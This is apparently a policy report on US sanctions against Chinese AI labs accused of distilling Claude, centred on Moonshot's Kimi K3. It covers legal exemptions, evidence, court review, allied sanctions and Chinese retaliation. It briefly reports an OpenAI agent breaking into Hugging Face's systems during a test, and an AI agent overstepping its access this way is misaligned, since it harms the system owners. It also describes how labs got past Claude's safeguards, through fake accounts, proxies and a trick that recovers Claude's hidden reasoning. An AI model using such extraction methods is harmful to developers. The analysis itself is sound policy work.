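The argument for including weights rests first on the statute's wording. A file of numbers is information in the ordinary sense, Congress protected every format, and the CD-ROMs on its list often contained software. Researchers also publish weights so others can study them and check their results. Congress's 1994 conference report said that embargoes should not restrict information protected by the First Amendment, and federal appeals courts have held that computer source code can qualify as protected speech.

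The argument against is that nearly all the statute's examples are things people read, watch or hear. People download weights to write software or answer customers, not to read several hundred billion numbers, which makes K3 look more like an engine than a book about engines. The Texas district court took a similar view of Tornado Cash, holding that source code had no protection insofar as people used it to carry out cryptocurrency transactions. The appeals court later decided the case on other grounds.

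The argument that the statute's protection covers a model seems somewhat stronger for the weights file alone, because the statute protects information "regardless of format" and makes no exception for information that a computer can use. The argument is much weaker for a hosted model, where the customer buys computing and never receives the weights.

The exemption also has an exception for material that the government controls for export on certain grounds related to weapons proliferation or terrorism. One court used this exception to uphold a rule that denied the exemption to software subject to export controls. Open weights have not been subject to such controls so far. The Biden administration's rule on model weights excluded public models, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, and BIS has since removed the classification for model weights altogether. But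 Mayer Brown warns that BIS's June order against two of Anthropic's closed models could set a precedent for other developers. If BIS controlled a published model because it could help someone build a weapon, the exemption might no longer protect it. The exception would be harder to apply if the only concern were hacking.

### What the TikTok and WeChat cases decided

In August 2020 President Trump used IEEPA against two Chinese apps, the video-sharing service TikTok and the messaging and payment service WeChat. The Commerce Department planned to bar American companies from providing services that the apps needed, such as distribution through app stores, but it did not forbid Americans to use the apps. Three federal courts stopped the restrictions before they took full effect.

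| Case | Who sued | Main ground for stopping the restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| *Marland v. Trump* | people who made videos for TikTok | the videos were informational materials, and cutting off the app's suppliers indirectly regulated them |
| *TikTok v. Trump* | TikTok and its owner, ByteDance | TikTok was likely to win on the same exemption, and on the one for personal messages |
| *U.S. WeChat Users Alliance v. Trump* | WeChat users | the ban probably violated users' right to free speech |

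In the TikTok cases, the government argued that it was regulating only business deals and that any effect on users was incidental. The courts rejected this because the restrictions would have made the app unusable. That reasoning would help anyone challenging a rule that let Americans own a copy of K3 but stopped American companies from storing or distributing it.

However, the courts were protecting users' videos, not TikTok's code. K3's users would have to show that the weights themselves count as information. They couldn't rely on the text K3 generates, because the exemption covers only imports and exports, and a copy running in Virginia generates its text there.

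The WeChat decision was based on the First Amendment, which protects American users regardless of the foreign company's rights. The judge accepted that the government had a significant security interest but found that the ban restricted far more speech than necessary. Many Chinese speakers in the United States had no real substitute for WeChat, and the government could have taken a narrower step, such as banning the app from its own devices. Most businesses that use K3 would have a weaker case than the WeChat users because they could switch to another model. A researcher who studies how K3 works could not switch and so would have a stronger case.

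A freeze on Moonshot's assets would be much easier to defend than a ban on sharing its model. Casey and colleagues find that free-speech challenges to asset freezes have typically failed, partly because courts see a freeze as restricting financial support, not expression. The government appealed all three app cases, but the appeals ended without a final ruling after President Biden withdrew Trump's orders in June 2021.

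Congress can avoid the exemption by passing a separate law. It did so in 2024, requiring ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business or lose access to app stores and hosting in the United States. The Supreme Court upheld that law in January 2025, mainly because of the data TikTok collected from its 170 million American users. A similar law against the weights of Chinese models would need a different justification, because a model that runs offline on an American company's computers sends no data to China.

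### The dispute over Chinese open models

In August 2025 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's technology adviser, suggested that the United States opposed export controls on open models, according to Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025). By July 2026 officials were discussing how to keep Chinese open models out of the United States. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* describes several options that officials had set aside before K3's release, then revived. One was an executive order that would make American companies liable for security breaches involving Chinese models they hosted. Officials also hoped that purchasing rules, threats of blacklisting and public pressure would persuade companies to drop the models without a ban.

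The first objection came from start-ups on 22 July, when the Little Tech Association and 179 start-ups published a letter against a broad ban. Huxiu reports that nearly half of the start-ups surveyed had built products directly on Chinese open-weight models, and that the association expected many companies to fail if they lost access. The survey came from a group campaigning against the ban, but heavy use is plausible because Chinese models can be much cheaper. According to Tom's Hardware, DeepSeek charged $0.87 for a million tokens (word fragments) of output from its V4-Pro model, while Anthropic charged $50 for the same amount from Fable 5.

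Two days later, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others argued in a second letter that American leadership depends on an open ecosystem rather than on any single closed model. They also objected to treating lawful distillation as theft. The letter had 25 signatories at first and 133 by 28 July, including OpenAI, which joined late.

Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on 27 July that the company opposed a blanket ban, according to TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* (2026). Amodei wanted to keep lower-risk open models available, test dangerous ones more strictly, tighten chip controls and act against large-scale extraction. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, accused the leading closed labs of wanting the government to eliminate their open competitors. Both camps had money at stake, since closed labs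 compete with open models and Nvidia sells the chips that companies use to run them.

There were security arguments both for and against a ban. The November House report says that Zhipu's latest open model could build complete tools for breaking into computers, and that anyone could strip out its safeguards for a few thousand dollars. But ChinaTechNews' *Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI* (2026) notes that Hugging Face used an earlier Zhipu model to defend itself after an OpenAI agent broke into its systems during a test in July. A US ban would also leave the same model available to attackers everywhere else.

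*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that, by mid-October, the US government had not imposed a blanket ban on these models or put any lab on the Entity List over distillation. Zhou describes a narrower response of technical defences, limits on government purchasing and support for American open models. Blacklisting a lab would not have stopped people from downloading its open models.

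Congress has looked more closely at the users. The two House committees began their inquiry in April and questioned Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. In November they reported that Chinese open models were widely used across the economy, but that much of this use was hard to track because a company can rename a model, adapt it and build it into another product. They recommended identifying which models are in use, building American alternatives and penalizing illicit extraction.

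Blocking a lab would impose costs on it without requiring anyone to trace the downloaded copies of its model. It could reduce the money available for the lab's next model, but it would not undo the release of any abilities the lab had copied from Claude.

### How a general licence could protect existing users

If OFAC blocked Moonshot without explanation, many companies would probably stop using K3 even if the law allowed it, because few company lawyers would want to test the meaning of "informational materials" in court. A general licence could reassure them by stating which uses OFAC permits.

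*Publication of Cyber-Related Sanctions Regulations Web General License 2* (2026) shows how OFAC can tie a licence to a purpose. In April 2026, OFAC authorised dealings with Anco Water Supply, a blocked company, if they were "ordinarily incident and necessary to the treatment or distribution of drinking water". A licence for K3 could similarly cover everything necessary to download, run, fine-tune and host weights that Moonshot published before a certain date. It would also need to cover later security fixes, or users could not safely maintain the model.

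The cut-off date would give American companies a reason to move away from Moonshot over time, because they could keep K3 but might not be able to adopt its successor. This would work only if OFAC had the power to prohibit the successor. If finished weights are exempt information, OFAC cannot stop Americans from downloading a new version by leaving it out of a licence.

Customers of Moonshot's own service would need time to switch. The October licence for MiraclePlus gave its partners three months. OFAC's *General License GG* (2026), issued two days later under the Iran programme, gave people dealing with another blocked company about 30 days and required any payment to a blocked person to go into a blocked account. That condition would keep money from Moonshot, but Moonshot might then cut off its American customers at once because it could not use their payments.

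If the government sanctioned Moonshot under PAIPA instead, OFAC would have to make clear that the older exemptions still applied. One of its October licences allows transactions already authorised under the cyber-sanctions regulations. According to OFAC's *What does Cuba-related General License (GL) 1 … authorize?*, a similarly titled licence for Cuba covers transactions that the older rules either authorise or exempt. Explicitly including exempt transactions in a licence for an AI lab would prevent a dispute over whether "authorised" includes information that never needed authorisation.

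A licence is still less secure than an exemption, because OFAC can revoke it whenever policy changes. A start-up that expects to rely on K3 for five years might therefore switch to another model anyway, especially if its investors or customers don't want to depend on OFAC's permission.

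## What proof does a listing need, and can the target challenge it?

Before blocking Moonshot over Kimi K3, OFAC would need evidence that could hold up in court. Officials would have to show who queried the American model and how those users got access. Depending on the legal authority, officials might also have to show what the lab obtained or whether it trained a model on the answers. The American developer's records are good evidence of access, but training usually happens on computers that neither the developer nor the US government can inspect.

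### What a developer's records can prove

Anthropic relies heavily on metadata, which is information about a request other than its content, such as the account that sent it. In February it used metadata to trace some of the accounts in DeepSeek's campaign to specific researchers at the lab.

Proxy services make it harder to prove which lab sent a request. Anthropic reported in September that Moonshot had relayed customers' requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. Some accounts that Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. An investigator who assumed that each account served one lab would have blamed Alibaba for other companies' traffic.

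The content of the requests can show their purpose. Alibaba's operators attached a fixed instruction to each request that made Claude write out its reasoning between text tags, in a form that was easy to turn into training data. At its peak the campaign produced nearly three million exchanges a day. An honest business might send that many requests, but it would have little reason to collect the reasoning this way.

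The records occasionally cover training too. SenseTime used Claude to write its distillation software and to launch and monitor training runs, so Anthropic could see some of what happened to the transcripts. Without such records, officials would need internal documents, intercepted messages or an insider willing to testify. Prosecutors had documents in Linwei Ding's case, including presentations to investors, but an engineer in Beijing would take a serious personal risk by giving American officials similar material.

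### Can tests identify a copied model?

Researchers are also developing tests that look for traces of one model in another. The most promising ones use text watermarks. A language model chooses each word partly at random, and a watermark makes those choices follow a pattern generated from a secret key. Readers can't see the pattern, but someone with the key can check for it. Another model trained on enough watermarked answers may pick up a faint version of the pattern.

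Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026) tested this on 1,200 student models in *Watermark Basins*. They asked each student maths questions and used a small separate model to convert its answers into a mathematical fingerprint. They then compared this with fingerprints of the teacher's answers, made with the real key and with decoy keys. The probability that a suspect matches the real key better than all 999 decoys by chance is one in 1,000.

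At that threshold, the test caught 79 percent of the distilled models under the watermark setting that was easiest to detect and 45 percent under the hardest. The best earlier test caught 29 percent and 1.3 percent, respectively. A positive result is therefore strong evidence of distillation, but the test misses too many distilled models for a negative result to clear a lab.

The largest student in the study had 8.2 billion parameters, while K3 has 2.8 trillion, about 340 times as many. Further training on unmarked text also weakened the test, though someone who could examine the student's weights could still find the signal easily. That would help with K3, because anyone can download its weights. But even a perfect test would not show how the lab obtained the marked text. The lab might have used fraudulent accounts, bought transcripts from a vendor or collected Claude's answers from public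 websites.

Tests that don't need a watermark are less reliable. *Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a method for identifying the examples used to distil a model. On one dataset, the method scored 0.855 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Older methods scored between 0.435 and 0.474.

In *Poster* (2026), a preliminary study, combining many examples perfectly separated distilled models from independent ones, whereas single examples barely distinguished them. But the researchers had trained the models themselves, so they knew what each group looked like. They also found that the raw score could not guarantee a low rate of false accusations, which is what a court would care about most.

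Checking whether a model has memorised particular text may miss distillation. *How Much Is Left Matters* (2026) cites a test in which a model was given the first 60 percent of each maths problem in a set and completed 54.6 percent of the problems word for word. Two distilled models built on the same model family completed between 0.2 and 3.4 percent. The study describes this blind spot as possible but unproven.

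Similar mistakes or turns of phrase are even weaker evidence, because so much of Claude's writing is online that a lab's model could pick them up without the lab ever opening an account.

### The dispute over Kimi K3

Moonshot released K3 on 16 July 2026 and said it performed "competitively" with Anthropic's Fable 5, as Gordon (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory*. On 21 July, Treasury Secretary Bessent said the government would examine leading Chinese open-weight models for signs of theft, according to SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026).

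A day later, Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Fable to build K3. He said the lab had built an internal platform that could switch quickly between ways of reaching American models to avoid detection. Johnson (2026) noted in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable* that Kratsios did not explain how the government knew this.

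Moonshot did not respond to Johnson's request for comment before publication. China's commerce ministry flatly rejected the accusation in Beijing's first direct response, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that several researchers objected to the lack of evidence and some credited K3's performance to its technical innovations.

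The timing complicates the White House's case. Anthropic switched Fable 5 off after the Commerce Department's order of 12 June, and Commerce did not lift the order until 30 June, about two weeks before K3's release. Nobody could train a model of K3's size from scratch in two weeks, but a lab can add distilled answers late in training, when it fine-tunes a nearly finished model. Moonshot could also have collected some of Fable's answers before the shutdown.

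Bessent has also cited "watermarks" as evidence. If he meant Anthropic's text watermarks, the dates are again a problem. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, Claude models launched from 2 August 2026 carry watermarks from the start, and Anthropic is adding them to older models. K3 was already public by then, so it could not have learned the pattern unless Anthropic had been marking Claude's answers earlier without announcing it. Bessent may have used the word loosely to mean other traces of an American model.

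Anthropic's September report supports the general accusation against Moonshot but not the specific one about Fable. According to the report, Moonshot recovered Claude's hidden reasoning by saving the coded reference that Claude returns in its place, then opening a new session and getting Claude to convert the reference back into the full text.

However, Anthropic said that the campaigns it had found since February targeted its Opus models and that only one distillation case in the report involved Fable or the more powerful Mythos. That case was Zhipu's, not Moonshot's. Anthropic also named the versions of Alibaba's Qwen that it believed Claude's answers had helped train, but did not name any version of Kimi. Anthropic may have unpublished evidence, but on the public record it is much more likely that Moonshot trained on Claude's answers than that K3 came from Fable.

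Because Moonshot forwards customers' requests to Claude, an investigator who tests K3 through Moonshot's own service might receive answers that Claude wrote and conclude from them that K3 had learned to write like Claude. A fair test would have to use the downloaded weights.

OFAC may not need to settle any of this, because the unauthorised-access clause of the cyber-sanctions order depends on how the lab gained access and the threat this posed, not on which model it later trained. If the evidence about Fable is weak, officials would do better to leave it out.

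### How closely will a court look?

A court reviewing a designation normally examines the administrative record, the material officials considered when making their decision, rather than holding a trial. The agency cannot use later evidence to defend the original decision, but it can use that evidence to make a new one. The Pentagon did this in 2024 while Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors for cars, was challenging its place on the 1260H list. It cancelled the listing and imposed a new one the same day.

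Courts give the government considerable leeway on facts. In *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense* (2026), which concerned the same list, the Pentagon had to show that the drone maker DJI was receiving assistance through China's military planning system. It relied on a news article saying that DJI was one of 1,636 officially recognised technology centres and that such centres enjoyed subsidies and tax breaks. The D.C. Circuit accepted the inference that DJI was receiving these benefits and gave no weight to the denial by DJI's lawyers.

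They required only evidence that "a reasonable mind might accept as adequate", and cited an earlier OFAC case on deference to an agency's findings. Under that standard, Anthropic's description of the fraudulent accounts would probably be enough to show that Moonshot used them.

DJI also complained that the Pentagon had not listed Volkswagen, Nissan or Nokia Bell, which DJI said had the same official recognition. The court rejected this too, partly because nothing suggested that the Pentagon had considered those companies and decided not to list them. A Chinese lab would therefore probably gain little by pointing out that other companies distil their rivals' models.

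The government can still lose if its evidence has little to do with the legal test. In January 2021 the Pentagon put the phone maker Xiaomi on an earlier list of military companies, which triggered a ban on American investment. The Pentagon's main evidence was that Xiaomi invested in 5G and AI and that its founder had received a state award. A judge suspended the ban for Xiaomi in March. The judge noted that 5G and AI were becoming standard in consumer electronics and that more than 500 entrepreneurs had received the award, including the leaders of an infant-formula company. Two months later, the Pentagon agreed to remove Xiaomi from the list.

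Luokung, a Chinese mapping company, won a similar order in May 2021. The Pentagon had read the words "affiliated with" too broadly, and the judge found that Luokung's business dealings did not show the degree of control the law required.

In July 2025 a trial judge also rejected part of the Pentagon's interpretation in Hesai's case because that reading would have made some of the statute's words meaningless, according to Export Compliance Daily's *DC Court Upholds Hesai's Designation as Chinese Military Company* (2025). The judge still upheld the listing because the evidence met the narrower test.

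These cases suggest that distillation sanctions would be most vulnerable on questions of law. A court would probably accept that a lab used 5,000 fake accounts, but it would decide for itself whether Claude's answers were trade secrets or "economic resources". More evidence about the accounts would not help the government with either question.

### Secret evidence

IEEPA lets the government show classified evidence to the judge without showing it to the target. Congress added a similar rule for the 1260H list in 2024. If American spies discovered Moonshot's internal platform, the government could use their reports to support a designation, and Moonshot's lawyers would have to challenge it without reading the reports.

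The judge must read the secret evidence if the public evidence is not enough. In DJI's case, the Pentagon had blacked out its entire explanation of how the company contributed to China's defence industry. The trial judge upheld that finding without looking at the secret version. According to DealStreetAsia's *Chinese drone maker DJI gets fresh chance to escape Pentagon's blacklist*, the appeals court found this was an error and told the lower court to reconsider. DJI stayed on the list in the meantime.

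### The right to answer before a listing

Four days after the DJI decision, Hesai won a broader victory. In *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense* (2026), the D.C. Circuit held that the Pentagon had violated the company's constitutional right to due process by not giving it the unclassified evidence and a chance to respond before making the listing final. Hesai did not have to show what evidence it would have submitted or that it would have changed the result. The court sent the case back for the Pentagon to follow the proper procedure, and Hesai may still end up on the list.

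To claim due process protection, a company must show more than damage to its reputation. DJI had lost on this issue mainly because it argued that its listing had largely shut it out of its business, which was hard to believe of the world's leading drone maker. Hesai met the requirement by pointing out that its listing automatically barred it from certain government contracts.

The ruling may help Alibaba, which the Pentagon added to the same list on 8 June 2026, according to Holland & Knight (2026). If the Pentagon gave Alibaba no chance to respond before the listing, Alibaba could make Hesai's argument.

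OFAC has more freedom to act without warning. The court in Hesai's case accepted that the government may postpone notice if it has a specific reason, and discussed an older case in which officials seized a yacht that its owner could otherwise have sailed away. Money in a bank is even easier to move, so OFAC normally freezes assets first and hears objections afterwards, and courts have generally allowed this.

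That excuse would be weaker for a milder sanction. If the president only barred American cloud companies from serving Moonshot, Moonshot would have no reason to hide assets. A lab that could show the sanction took away a legal right might therefore have a better claim to advance notice of a partial ban than of a full freeze.

A foreign company can claim these constitutional rights only if it has property or a substantial presence in the United States. In 2002, the D.C. Circuit rejected a due process claim from two Irish groups that had shown neither. Alibaba, whose shares trade in New York, should easily qualify. A lab with a few American customers and no office would have a harder time qualifying, although it could still argue that OFAC had misread the law or lacked evidence.

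### Petitions for removal and the Entity List

A company can also petition OFAC to remove it from the list. It may propose remedies, such as replacing managers or reorganising. An AI lab might also offer to let an outside auditor check its training data. OFAC can ask for more information and has no fixed deadline, and the company's assets stay frozen while it decides.

The lists differ in how easily a company can get off them:

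| List | Request for removal | Review in court |
|---|---|---|
| SDN List, under the cyber-sanctions order | petition to OFAC | ordinary review, with deference on facts |
| PAIPA sanctions | none set out in the act, though OFAC's general procedure presumably applies | probably ordinary review, but untested |
| Entity List | request to the End-User Review Committee, which must agree unanimously | only constitutional claims and clear breaches of BIS's authority |
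| 1260H list | request to the Pentagon | ordinary review, with deference on facts |

Entity List decisions are hard to overturn in court because the Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS from the judicial-review provisions of the Administrative Procedure Act, the law companies normally use to challenge federal agencies. A listed company therefore cannot win just by showing that BIS had weak evidence or explained its decision poorly.

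Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company that BIS listed over alleged forced labour, argued that BIS had no power to list companies for human-rights abuses. In 2022 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the listing because BIS had not clearly exceeded its authority. BIS still needs specific facts about a company, but a court is unlikely to check how strong those facts are.

### Building a record on distillation

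Both uses of PAIPA so far followed a criminal conviction, though the act doesn't expressly require one. According to China Money Network, the State Department said Justice Department and FBI investigations preceded the October sanctions. In 2024, Law360's *US Intellectual Property-Based Sanctions Could Be Imminent* asked whether the government would wait for a court to find theft, and these two cases don't settle the question. The government has no comparable conviction to rely on for distillation.

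The evidence would come largely from Anthropic, which competes with the labs it accuses. A court that accepts a news article as evidence is unlikely to reject detailed records from the victim. But a listing would be easier to defend if officials checked the raw records themselves and compared them with evidence from OpenAI, Google, payment companies and the proxy services. Officials should also address evidence that contradicts their case. For example, if the government claimed that Moonshot had distilled Fable, Moonshot's lawyers would quote Anthropic's September report.

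The record should match each finding to the words of the legal authority. For the unauthorised-access clause, it needs evidence that the lab knew of Anthropic's ban and returned under false names, and evidence of a significant threat. A PAIPA record would also need to identify the secret, such as the hidden reasoning that Moonshot recovered. Dates need particular care. The September advisory was wrong about when DeepSeek could have distilled Claude Sonnet 4.5. One such mistake in the record might not defeat a designation, but it would give a judge a reason to doubt the other findings.

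Anthropic may not want the government to use the company's best evidence. If courts apply the Hesai ruling to AI sanctions, the target will be entitled to see the unclassified material, which could include details of how Anthropic spotted the fake accounts. Moonshot could use those details to hide its next campaign. The government could ask a court to let it redact the methods or provide a summary, but withholding more would make it harder for Moonshot to respond and make the case more like the one the Pentagon lost.

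## What can allied governments impose, and how can China answer?

A lab that OFAC has blocked can still keep money in London, rent servers in Frankfurt and sell to customers in Sydney, unless those governments also sanction it. The EU, the United Kingdom and Australia all have sanctions programmes for cyberattacks, which predate the dispute over AI models. China can punish companies for carrying out foreign sanctions, so a bank or cloud provider that operates both there and in a country enforcing the sanctions may break one country's law by obeying the other's.

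### Three programmes for cyberattacks

The EU's programme is based on the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2019/796* (2019) and a matching decision. They define a cyberattack as accessing a computer system, interfering with the system or its data, or intercepting data, without due authorisation from the rights holder. Interfering with data includes stealing data or intellectual property. The attack must have a link outside the EU, such as foreign servers or backers, and a "significant effect". To judge the effect, governments can consider the victim's losses, the attacker's gains, and how much commercially sensitive data the attacker accessed.

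The UK replaced the EU regulation with its own rules at the end of 2020, and Australia amended its sanctions law in 2021 to cover cyberattacks.

| | EU | UK | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct | unauthorised access to systems, or interference with systems or data | much the same | causing, assisting or being complicit in a cyber incident |
| Harm | a significant effect, or the potential for one | several alternatives, including economic loss or harm to the victim's commercial interests | the incident must be significant |
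| Who decides | all 27 governments, unanimously | the foreign secretary | the foreign minister, with the attorney-general's agreement |
| Main measures | asset freeze and travel ban | asset freeze and travel ban | asset freeze and travel ban |

The British test is the easiest to meet, because commercial harm to the victims can be enough and one minister can act on reasonable grounds for suspicion.

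The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (CFSP) 2019/797* (2019) sets out the EU's unanimity rule, which gives every member state a veto. Steptoe's *Sanctions Update* reports that Hungary was for months the main obstacle to EU sanctions on Israeli settlers. Ministers reached agreement in May 2026, two days after a new Hungarian prime minister took office. A government that depends on Chinese investment could hold up an AI listing in the same way. After seven years, the EU's cyber programme covered only 19 people and seven entities.

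An EU listing also restricts less than an OFAC listing. It freezes the target's assets and forbids anyone to give the target money or other economic resources, but it does not ban all dealings with the target. A German company could not pay a listed lab for its online service, but it could probably run the lab's open-weight model on its own computers, since the lab would receive nothing.

EU companies are not liable if they did not know, and had no reasonable cause to suspect, that they were breaking the rules. A cloud provider deceived by a lab's shell company would therefore be safer under EU law than under US law, where OFAC can fine companies for accidental violations. The EU rules bind only EU nationals, EU companies and business done in the EU, so a cloud provider in Singapore with no European business does not have to follow them. Some neighbouring countries do adopt the rules, however.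 The Brussels Times' *8 non-EU countries align with EU cyber-sanctions* reports that eight countries, including Albania, agreed to follow the programme's latest renewal, which runs to May 2027.

### The Cloud Hopper listings

The EU has already sanctioned people over the theft of commercial data. In Operation Cloud Hopper, a Chinese hacking group that researchers call APT10 broke into IT service providers and used that access to reach the providers' clients. On 30 July 2020 the EU sanctioned two Chinese hackers, Gao Qiang and Zhang Shilong, and Huaying Haitai, the Tianjin company that had employed them.

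The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (CFSP) 2020/1127* (2020) sanctioned hackers who had targeted multinational companies on six continents and "gained unauthorised access to commercially sensitive data", which caused significant economic loss. The EU did not claim that they had damaged a power grid or interfered in an election, so the theft of model weights would fit this precedent well.

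The EU could try to sanction hackers who stole weights from Anthropic in California, because the victim might not have to be European. The EU can respond to attacks on other countries when this serves its foreign policy, and it described Cloud Hopper partly in those terms, although the victims were companies. But Cloud Hopper also hit companies inside the EU, so it is not a clear precedent for a case with only American victims.

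The listings covered the hackers and their employer, but no company that had used the stolen data. The EU can list people who carry out, support or take part in an attack, and people "associated with" them. Unlike the US cyber-sanctions order, the EU rules have no separate ground for listing those who receive or use what someone else stole. To list a commercial lab that got stolen weights from state hackers, the EU would have to show that the lab had helped the hackers or was associated with them.

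### Could these programmes reach an insider or a distiller?

An employee who copies confidential files (case B) usually has permission to use the employer's computers, but not to take the data away. The EU definition still covers this copying, because it includes actions not authorised by the owner of the system *or the data*. If a Beijing start-up directed an engineer at a Paris lab to copy the lab's training code, the foreign-link requirement would also be met. An engineer who left with the same knowledge only in their own memory would probably fall outside all three programmes, which cover only things done to computers and data.

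For distillation through fraudulent accounts (case C), the main question is whether the lab's access was authorised. The unauthorised-access clause of the US cyber-sanctions order raises the same question. The EU would also have to find a significant effect. The attacker's gain and the nature of the data both count towards that finding, and the data would support it most if the lab had extracted hidden reasoning. Britain could rely on the harm to the developer's business. In Australia, the minister would have to decide whether millions of ordinary-looking requests amount to a "cyber incident".

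The EU programme could also protect European developers, which the bills in Congress leave out. If a Chinese lab used false accounts to distil a closed model made by the French company Mistral, the EU could treat the campaign as an attack on one of its own companies.

No ally appears to have sanctioned anyone for stealing AI technology. The EU's most recent Chinese targets were hacking companies. Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted restrictive measures against entities* records that in March 2026 the EU listed Anxun, its two co-founders and Integrity Technology Group, whose products it said hackers had used to compromise more than 65,000 devices. OFAC had blocked Integrity 14 months earlier, so an AI lab sanctioned by the United States could have a long time to move its money before the EU followed.

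### How China can punish a company for obeying

China has built up its own sanctions laws since 2020. Four of them matter most to a company that has to carry out an American sanction:

| Instrument | Whom it targets | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law (2021) | people and companies that help draft, approve or carry out sanctions on China | freeze property in China, refuse entry, ban dealings |
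| Unreliable Entity List (2020) | foreign companies that China considers a danger to its interests | ban trade with and investment in China, impose fines, restrict travel |
| Regulations on foreign laws (April 2026) | anyone who carries out a foreign measure that Beijing has declared improper | order them to stop, impose fines, expose them to lawsuits, restrict trade and data transfers |
| Export controls | foreign buyers and users of sensitive Chinese goods | cut off supplies, including rare earths |

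China has used its Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law and Unreliable Entity List mostly against companies that do hardly any business in China. WilmerHale's *China Tightens Sanctions and Trade Restrictions Amid US-China Trade Ceasefire* counts 39 additions under the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law in 2025, down from 113 the year before, while additions to the Unreliable Entity List rose from three to 76. Most of the targets were defence companies involved in arms sales to Taiwan. Beijing has also tended to list the arms-making subsidiary of a large group but not the parent, whose other products it may need.

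The same measures would hurt a bank or cloud company with staff, customers and property in China much more than they would hurt the developers that complain about distillation. Anthropic, for example, does not sell Claude in China, so it has little there for Beijing to take.

The April 2026 regulations are the most direct threat to companies that comply. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Unveils New Rules to Crack Down on “Malicious Entities”*, the process has several steps:

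1. A department of the State Council, China's cabinet, decides whether a foreign measure is an improper use of that country's law outside its borders. It considers international law, the harm to China, and how closely the foreign country is connected to the conduct.
2. If the department announces that the measure is improper, nobody may carry it out or help to do so. Chinese citizens and organisations can apply for an exemption.
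3. Officials can inspect a suspected company's records, question its managers and order it to stop complying.
4. Any Chinese person or company that suffers a loss can sue for compensation in a Chinese court.
5. The government can also put foreign companies that promote or help carry out the measure on a new list, then freeze their assets, bar them from trade and stop Chinese organisations from giving them data.

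Steptoe calls this the Malicious Entity List, though Geopolitechs translates it with the same name as the 2020 list.

The first step is open to dispute. The United States has an obvious connection to a campaign that used American servers to copy an American model, and an American bank that freezes a lab's account in New York is applying American law at home. Beijing would have a stronger case against a freeze in Shanghai, or against a threat to punish a Malaysian cloud company for serving the lab. But the regulations also tell officials to consider harm to China's interests and "other relevant factors", so officials could probably condemn almost any sanction on a major Chinese lab.

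### Rare earths

China's export controls can hurt companies that have never operated in China. China refines most of the world's rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for the powerful magnets in motors, hard drives and many weapons. In April 2025 it began requiring export licences for seven of them, and that October it announced worldwide controls, which it then suspended under the trade truce with the United States. Under a licensing system, officials can delay a company's application without having to accuse it of obeying American sanctions.

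China can also restrict exports to specific companies. *China adds 10 US firms to export control list* (Tao and Qi, 2026) reported in June 2026 that China had barred exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, to ten American companies, including the rare-earth producers MP Materials and USA Rare Earth. China also applied the ban abroad by prohibiting suppliers in other countries from passing Chinese-made dual-use goods on to these companies. A Chinese expert quoted in the article described the move as a response to American blacklists of companies with alleged military ties. The Pentagon had put Alibaba on such a list two weeks earlier.

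According to WilmerHale, the commerce ministry can list buyers that break its rules on how they use the goods, endanger China's national security, or use the goods for terrorism. Obeying US sanctions is not in itself a ground for listing, but the national-security ground is broad enough to give the ministry considerable discretion.

### A bank between two laws

Suppose OFAC blocks Moonshot, and Moonshot has an account at the Shanghai branch of an American bank. The branch is a US person, so it must freeze the account and report it to OFAC. If it lets Moonshot withdraw $10 million, OFAC can fine the bank up to $20 million.

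If Beijing declares the American sanction improper, the freeze breaks Chinese law, and Moonshot can sue the bank for its losses. Officials can order the branch to release the money. If it refuses, they can fine it, limit its business and restrict the data it sends to New York.

The bank could ask OFAC for a licence to release the money, but OFAC has no duty to grant one. It could also ask Beijing for an exemption, but the regulations offer exemptions only to Chinese citizens and organisations, and a branch of an American bank may not qualify. A subsidiary incorporated in Shanghai probably would, as would a Chinese bank that wanted to drop Moonshot to protect its dollar business. The American bank might instead have closed the account before the sanction, citing commercial reasons, and hoped that neither government would look closely.

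An American cloud company would face a similar choice over a blocked lab's servers, with an added risk. If Beijing listed the company, Chinese customers might no longer be allowed to store data with it.

A dispute over Iranian oil shows how Beijing may handle such conflicts. The United States had sanctioned five independent Chinese refineries for buying the oil. In May 2026 China's commerce ministry ordered everyone in the country not to recognise or comply with those sanctions, the first use of China's 2021 blocking rules. Yet China's financial regulator reportedly advised banks to hold off on new loans to the same refineries. Steptoe thinks the regulator wanted to protect the banks and limit escalation.

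The banks could therefore avoid the dealings most likely to provoke Washington, despite the public order to ignore the sanctions. If Beijing handled sanctions on an AI lab the same way, the lab could keep its existing accounts but might struggle to borrow. An American bank could not count on the same tolerance, because Beijing has less reason to protect it.

### What Beijing has said, and what it has done

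China's commerce ministry responded to the American threats over Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026. It called them "AI hegemony" and said the accusations had no factual or legal basis, according to China Daily's *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026). It also alleged that "many US AI companies have distilled Chinese models", according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *China Criticizes US 'Smearing, Sanction Threats' Against Chinese AI Firms* (2026).

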